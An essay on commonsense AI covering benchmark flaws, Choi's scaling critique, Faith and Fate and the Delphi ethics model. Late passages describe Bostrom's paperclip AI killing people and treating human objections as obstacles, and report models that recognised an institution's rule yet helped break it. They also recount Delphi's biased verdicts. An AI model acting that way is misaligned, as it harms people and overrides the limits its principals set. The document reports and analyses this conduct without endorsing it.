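A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. SWAG was nearly saturated within months. WinoGrande lasted longer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% by 2022, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which had seen only a few examples. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered about 92% of the public validation questions correctly in a 2025 audit by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (first titled *What the HellaSwag?*).

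| Test | Questions | People | Best model at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | 113,000 | 88% | 59.2% | 86.7% (BERT) |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 70,000 | 95.6% | 47.3% | about 92% (Qwen 2.5) |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 43,972 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 91.2% (UNICORN); 87.5% (GPT-4) |

These later scores are already old as of late 2026, and the strongest current models would probably do better. An improvement on HellaSwag would be hard to detect, because the remaining gap is smaller than the share of questions with errors in the answer key.

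### Faulty questions and leaked answers

One HellaSwag question describes a man floating casually in the water as he is pulled on a water ski. The official answer is that he "struggles a little bit as he talks about it". *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) uses this question as an example and considers the other options implausible, but many people would surely choose the one that says he "goes over several speeds, trying to stay upright".

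Chizhov and colleagues looked for such problems in all 10,042 validation questions. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to review the questions and checked a sample of its judgments against two sets of human reviews. The model found more than one correct option in 8.0% of the questions and a wrong official answer in 1.1%. It also found language errors in 24.1% of the correct answers and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong answers. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong answer was absurd whatever the situation, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

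The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because wrong answers are supposed to be implausible. But a model can reject an absurd answer without reading the question. To measure this, the team deleted the situation, as HellaSwag had done with SWAG. Qwen 2.5 still chose the right ending about 70% of the time. Across the models, an average of 68% of answers stayed the same, and all ten models answered 18% of the questions correctly without the situation.

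Chizhov and colleagues took this to mean that the situation played no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That goes too far, because a model that picks an ending for a bad reason when it sees only the endings may pick the same one for a good reason when it can read the whole question. Qwen 2.5 also scored about 22 points higher when it could read the situation. The experiment does show that a model can score 70% on HellaSwag without any reasoning about what happens next.

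PIQA has a similar problem. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it, on a test where guessing gives 50%. On WinoGrande, the same model fell to chance when the sentence was removed. WinoGrande's format avoids the problem because the options are only one or two words and don't reveal the answer by themselves.

High scores may also come from leakage, meaning that a model's training data included the questions and answers. The validation answers for HellaSwag and WinoGrande are public, and most researchers report scores on the validation questions because the test answers are hidden.

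Direct evidence on leakage is limited. Chizhov and colleagues argued that leakage is not the main reason models can answer HellaSwag questions without the situation. Many of the answers that stayed the same when the situation was removed were wrong, and a model that had memorized the answer key would have gotten them right. They also found no significant difference in how validation questions behaved when they closely resembled HellaSwag's training questions. Neither test rules out leakage for a particular model, as the team accepted for models with undisclosed training data.

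### How far people agree

Fixing the answer key would help only if each question had a single right answer. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania studied how much common sense people share. As CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains, 2,046 people each read 50 statements from a pool of 4,407 and answered whether they agreed with each one and whether most other people would. Whiting and Watts then looked for groups whose members all agreed on the same set of statements. Most of these groups had few members or agreed on few statements. This result relies partly on a model's predictions, because nobody rated the whole pool.

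Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same ratings to score each statement. If *d* is the share of people who agree with it, and *a* is the share who correctly predict the majority view, then:

consensus *c* = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|

score = √(*c* × *a*)

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. For example, 86% agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, which gives a consensus of 0.73. Since 95% predicted the majority correctly, the statement scored 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", for a consensus of 0.14.

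The researchers split the participants into random halves and compared how each half scored the statements. The correlation was 0.60, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They read this as only moderate agreement about what counts as common sense. But each half supplied only about a dozen ratings per statement, so some of the mismatch must be due to chance. Also, more than a third of the statements were aphorisms or came from news stories and political campaign emails, which few people would put in a test of common sense. Agreement was higher on plain facts and on the physical world.

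The finding is therefore a bigger problem for Social IQa than for questions about pianos and suitcases. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) note that people score 90% or less on Social IQa. They doubt that people are simply wrong on the rest, since the answer key also came from people. In two other commonsense tests, they found that inconsistent labeling could change the measured human score by almost 10% and ChatGPT's by more than 4%. Differences of a few points between models on such tests may mean nothing.

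Nguyen and colleagues also gave the statements to 35 language models and scored them on how often they shared and predicted the majority view. Twenty-five ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of the participants. The test is a useful check on claims that models have human-level common sense, but it measures conformity more than reasoning. A model that rejects the saying about showing up loses credit, even though 9 of 21 people also rejected it.

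### Why developers still use the tests

A test that is too easy for the strongest models can still be useful for comparing weaker ones. Chizhov and colleagues criticized HellaSwag but accepted that it may provide "a useful engineering signal" alongside other tests. In their results, small models' scores varied widely. Among models with 1 billion parameters, Pythia scored about 46% and Llama 3.2 scored 62%, while SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, scored about 70%. WinoGrande scores also differ between models of different sizes. *WinoWhat* lists 69.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 80.2% for the largest.

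The format also suits models that have not yet learned to follow instructions, including ones partway through pretraining, because the model does not have to write anything. The developer attaches each ending to the situation and averages the log probabilities that the model gives to the ending's tokens. The ending with the highest average counts as the model's answer. A team can run the same questions on two small models trained on different data and keep the data that gave the better result.

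The average tends to rise with an ending's length, and Llama 3.2 scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest but 59% when it was not. A team that selects training data by HellaSwag score may partly be selecting for a preference for long, grammatical text.

HellaSwag nevertheless remains a standard choice. Chizhov and colleagues found it in the 2025 technical reports for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 (Ai2's own open model), and they still call it one of the most popular default tests in the 2026 revision of their paper. They also released BenCheck, a software package that checks other tests for the same faults. Deleting HellaSwag's bad questions would not fully repair it, because that would remove most of the video questions and leave a test mainly of whether a model can complete how-to articles.

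## What the program argued about the limits of large models

Language models grew quickly while Mosaic was building its graphs and tests, and Choi became a prominent critic of the idea that making them larger would be enough. In her 2022 essay, she wrote that ordinary language models "fall far short of robust commonsense intelligence" and that massive scale alone does not give them human values. She supported the first claim with COMET's success on events that general models of the time handled badly, and the second with Delphi, a model Ai2 had trained to make moral judgments.

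In her April 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi compared scaling to trying to reach the Moon by making the tallest building taller an inch at a time. Children acquire basic common sense without reading a trillion words, so she thought a method that needed so much text must be missing something. A language model learns to predict the next word and acquires knowledge as a by-product, whereas people form hypotheses about the world and test them. She proposed smaller models trained on knowledge that people could inspect and correct, including commonsense graphs, collections of moral norms and the output of symbolic knowledge distillation.

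Her position was less firm than the Moon comparison suggests. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked whether she was sure, she said nobody yet knew whether scaling could get all the way there. She added that even if it did, only a few companies could create and own such models.

The claim about scale is also hard to test, because no leading system relied on scale alone. As Choi told the audience, the newest models also learned from examples written by people and from human ratings of their answers. So neither GPT-4's mistakes nor its successors' improvements show what scale alone can do. It is easier to check whether later models, however developers improved them, still made the kind of mistake she described.

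### Drying clothes in the sun

One of Choi's examples was a laundry question: if five items of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun, how long would 30 take? The answer is still five hours if there is room to spread them out, but GPT-4 answered 30 hours. *Orca* (2023) records similar mistakes by other models: ChatGPT and Orca, a model built at Microsoft, answered 30 hours, and an open model called Vicuna answered 150.

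Choi kept asking the chatbot similar questions, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis recorded the results in *Whack-A-Mole*, a poem dedicated to her. By June 18, 2023, the chatbot answered the original question correctly. She then asked how long 20 items would take if five took ten hours, and it answered 40 hours. Two months later it got that version right too, so she told it that a shirt takes three hours and a pair of pants five, and asked about two shirts. It answered six hours.

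Davis concluded that the system learned the answer to each question without grasping that wet clothes dry in parallel. That is plausible, but a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and a few exchanges can't show whether a change is lasting or due to chance. The model may also have trained on Choi's widely shared example instead of improving generally.

Later models do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2025, answered that three shirts would take the same hour as one if they all had enough space and sun. Part of the improvement comes from thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) gives a single example about drying T-shirts, in which the answer is 15 hours without thinking mode and 5 hours with it. The example is not a systematic test.

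Many models still failed similar questions in 2026. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but 42 of the 53 models said to walk when asked once. GPT-5 answered correctly, but the newer GPT-5.2 did not. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 trick questions. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and the best model scored 80.3%, with thinking mode adding only about three points.

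In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues investigated why models make these mistakes. They wrote 1,145 requests that each contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake in 54.8% of cases, and eight models scored below 30%. The team selected requests that had made a model fail, so these figures do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

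When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models often answered correctly. Simple changes to the prompt also removed much of the problem without retraining, which would be surprising if the knowledge were missing. These results suggest that many of the remaining failures are in using knowledge the models already have. This complicates Choi's explanation in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?* (2024) that models are less likely to acquire what people leave unsaid.

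### Faith and Fate

Mosaic's researchers also looked for the limits of large models on problems with many steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, on three tasks: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking any two that are next to each other.

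The team represented each problem as a graph of steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then you multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put the 3 after it to make 343. Each intermediate result is a point in the graph, with arrows from the numbers used to calculate it. A problem's depth is the length of its longest chain of arrows, so the team could measure how accuracy changed as problems became deeper or needed more results at once.

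ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer. To test whether the models had seen too few examples, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions that showed every step did not fix this, and neither did training for much longer, at a cost of $90,000.

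Some partly correct answers came from shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can correctly predict that 123 × 457 ends in 1 without doing the rest of the calculation. Dziri and colleagues also checked how often the partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared in the training data. They concluded that the model succeeded partly by matching fragments of that data, without learning the general procedure.

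People also reuse fragments, such as memorized times tables when they multiply on paper. The models' failure on longer numbers is better evidence of a limit, because someone who has learned the method can multiply numbers of any length, given enough time and paper.

### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues argued that long problems have a further difficulty, because one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance of getting all *n* steps right is:

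P = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises to 90%. Thinking mode makes such corrections possible. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues explain that a model that answers directly has difficulty changing course because it builds on whatever it wrote first, and that developers introduced thinking mode partly to counter this.

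The error rate per step can also be very low. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on multiplication problems with the steps written out, then gradually removed the steps. The model learned to multiply pairs of nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The usual method needs 81 single-digit products before any adding, so a system using it could make no more than about one error in 8,000 steps to reach that accuracy. But the model had trained on numbers of that length, so the experiment does not address the objection about longer ones.

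Another assumption, that the model must carry out every step itself, doesn't hold when the model can use tools. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues built an agent, a language model that uses software tools in a loop, for structural analysis at an aircraft-engine manufacturer. The model read the instructions and adapted to unexpected units and file formats, while verified engineering software did the calculations. All ten runs gave correct results. This was one well-documented task supervised by engineers, but it shows how a developer can keep a long calculation from depending on a long chain of the model's guesses.

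*Faith and Fate* said that transformers could be limited "out-of-the-box" and recommended combining them with planning modules or methods for refining their answers. The results for the 2023 models are still informative about direct answers, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a system can do when it can check its work and use a calculator. By 2026, Wu and colleagues described language models as highly proficient at complex mathematics, even while documenting their everyday mistakes.

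A related Ai2 paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), compared models' ability to produce good work with their ability to understand it. In one set of tests, a model wrote an answer or produced an image, and models then had to pick the right option from several for the same task. In another, models answered questions about content that a model had generated. Models often matched or beat people at producing the work but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. A person who can write a good story can usually answer questions about it. The results suggest that this is less true of models, so fluent output is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. The image tests are harder to interpret because one system made the pictures and another was tested on understanding them.

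### Delphi

Ai2 released Delphi in October 2021 to find out whether a model could learn everyday moral judgments. A user typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as wrong or acceptable. Choi gave the example that helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. A list of simple rules would handle such cases poorly because a few added words can reverse the verdict.

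Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgments. Choi described it as a moral textbook for machines, similar in purpose to ATOMIC. People who checked Delphi's answers accepted 80% to 92% of them, depending on the test, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without further training. Choi took this as evidence that scale alone does not give a model human values.

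This comparison has the same weakness as the one in which COMET outperformed GPT-3, because only Delphi had been trained on judgments in the required form. The result supports the narrower claim that a pretrained model will not reliably give the judgments people want unless someone trains or prompts it to.

The public demo showed how fragile Delphi's judgments were. Users found that it approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, apparently because a pleasant phrase could outweigh the act it was attached to. They also found that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Delphi could fail in these ways despite a high test score because people trying to break a system ask very different questions from those in its test set.

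Talat and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that Delphi collected people's opinions about short, simplified situations and presented the pattern in those opinions as a moral verdict. Majority opinion among crowd workers does not settle whether an act is right. A one-sentence description also leaves out context that could change the judgment, and a model cannot take responsibility for its answer as a person can.

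Choi replied that AI systems should never serve as moral authorities or sources of ethical advice. She argued that they still need to learn to respect human values because they increasingly interact with people, and that behaving ethically does not make a machine an authority any more than it does a person. She also acknowledged Delphi's biases and said that the Norm Bank needed to represent more cultures. Her reply answers the worry about authority in principle, but the demo invited people to ask a machine for moral verdicts, and a disclaimer does little to change how people read them.

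The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, made a more modest claim. It described Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States, and reported limited cultural awareness and pervasive bias. The researchers also proposed using Delphi as one component among several AI systems and combining learned judgments with explicit moral principles. They largely conceded the point about whose morality Delphi had learned, but still claimed that a model can learn to predict it.

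### Paperclips, and acting on what you know

Choi argued that AI needs common sense about norms to be safe, not only to avoid giving offensive answers. In the TED talk, she used a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people to use them as raw material. She attributed this to the AI's lack of a basic understanding of human values. A rule against killing people would not be enough, because the AI might destroy all the trees instead. It also shouldn't steal, lie or spread fake news to get more paperclips, and nobody could list every such rule in advance. People don't need the list because they know how others expect them to behave.

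The argument is a good explanation of why literal instructions are dangerous, but Bostrom's example illustrates a different problem. His AI could know that people object to dying and kill them anyway, because its goal is to make paperclips and it treats human objections only as obstacles. More knowledge of norms might even help such a system predict and avoid resistance. Common sense would prevent harm caused by misunderstanding, but preventing deliberate harm also requires the system to give norms weight when it chooses what to do.

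Wu and colleagues' experiments bear on this gap, although they tested practical constraints, not moral ones. One group of requests involved breaking an institution's rules, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognized the problem but complied anyway in 43.9% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 11.5%. The results show that a model can identify a rule and still fail to act on it, which a test of moral judgments like Delphi's would miss. They are not evidence of anything like the paperclip maker's indifference, because the models had no goal of their own to pursue.

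### From one set of norms to many AIs

By July 2024 Choi gave large models more credit for what they had learned. She told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 had acquired an impressive amount of common sense, and that she had "never seen anything quite like that before in AI", but she still considered its common sense far more brittle than people's. She said it was unclear whether AI would need a body or emotions to get further, since a system that worked only with language could already do a lot. She also said that ChatGPT had probably been trained on the commonsense graph her lab had put online, so Mosaic may have contributed a little to the models she was criticizing.

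Choi's work on values had meanwhile moved away from having a model give a single verdict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) considers how AI systems could serve people whose values differ. A model might present several reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or reflect the spread of views in a population. *Modular Pluralism*, from the same year, describes a large model working with smaller ones trained to represent different communities. Both papers take up a question Delphi's critics had raised about whose values a model should learn.

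In November 2026 Choi and Carlos Guestrin extended the idea from values to ownership. On the website of their company, Noeri, they describe a future with many forms of intelligence, "built and owned by those who know their problems best". They write that the alternative is a single superintelligence owned by a few, whose blind spots would become everyone's. Noeri sells specialized AIs that companies train on their own data and keep, so the founders have a commercial interest in this view, although Choi had raised the same concern about concentrated power in 2023, before she had a product to sell.

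Having many AIs helps with blind spots only if they fail in different ways. Specialized models built on the same few general models, or trained on similar text, could share mistakes. Separate ownership would still give more people control over what their systems learn, but more owners would also decide which norms those systems follow.
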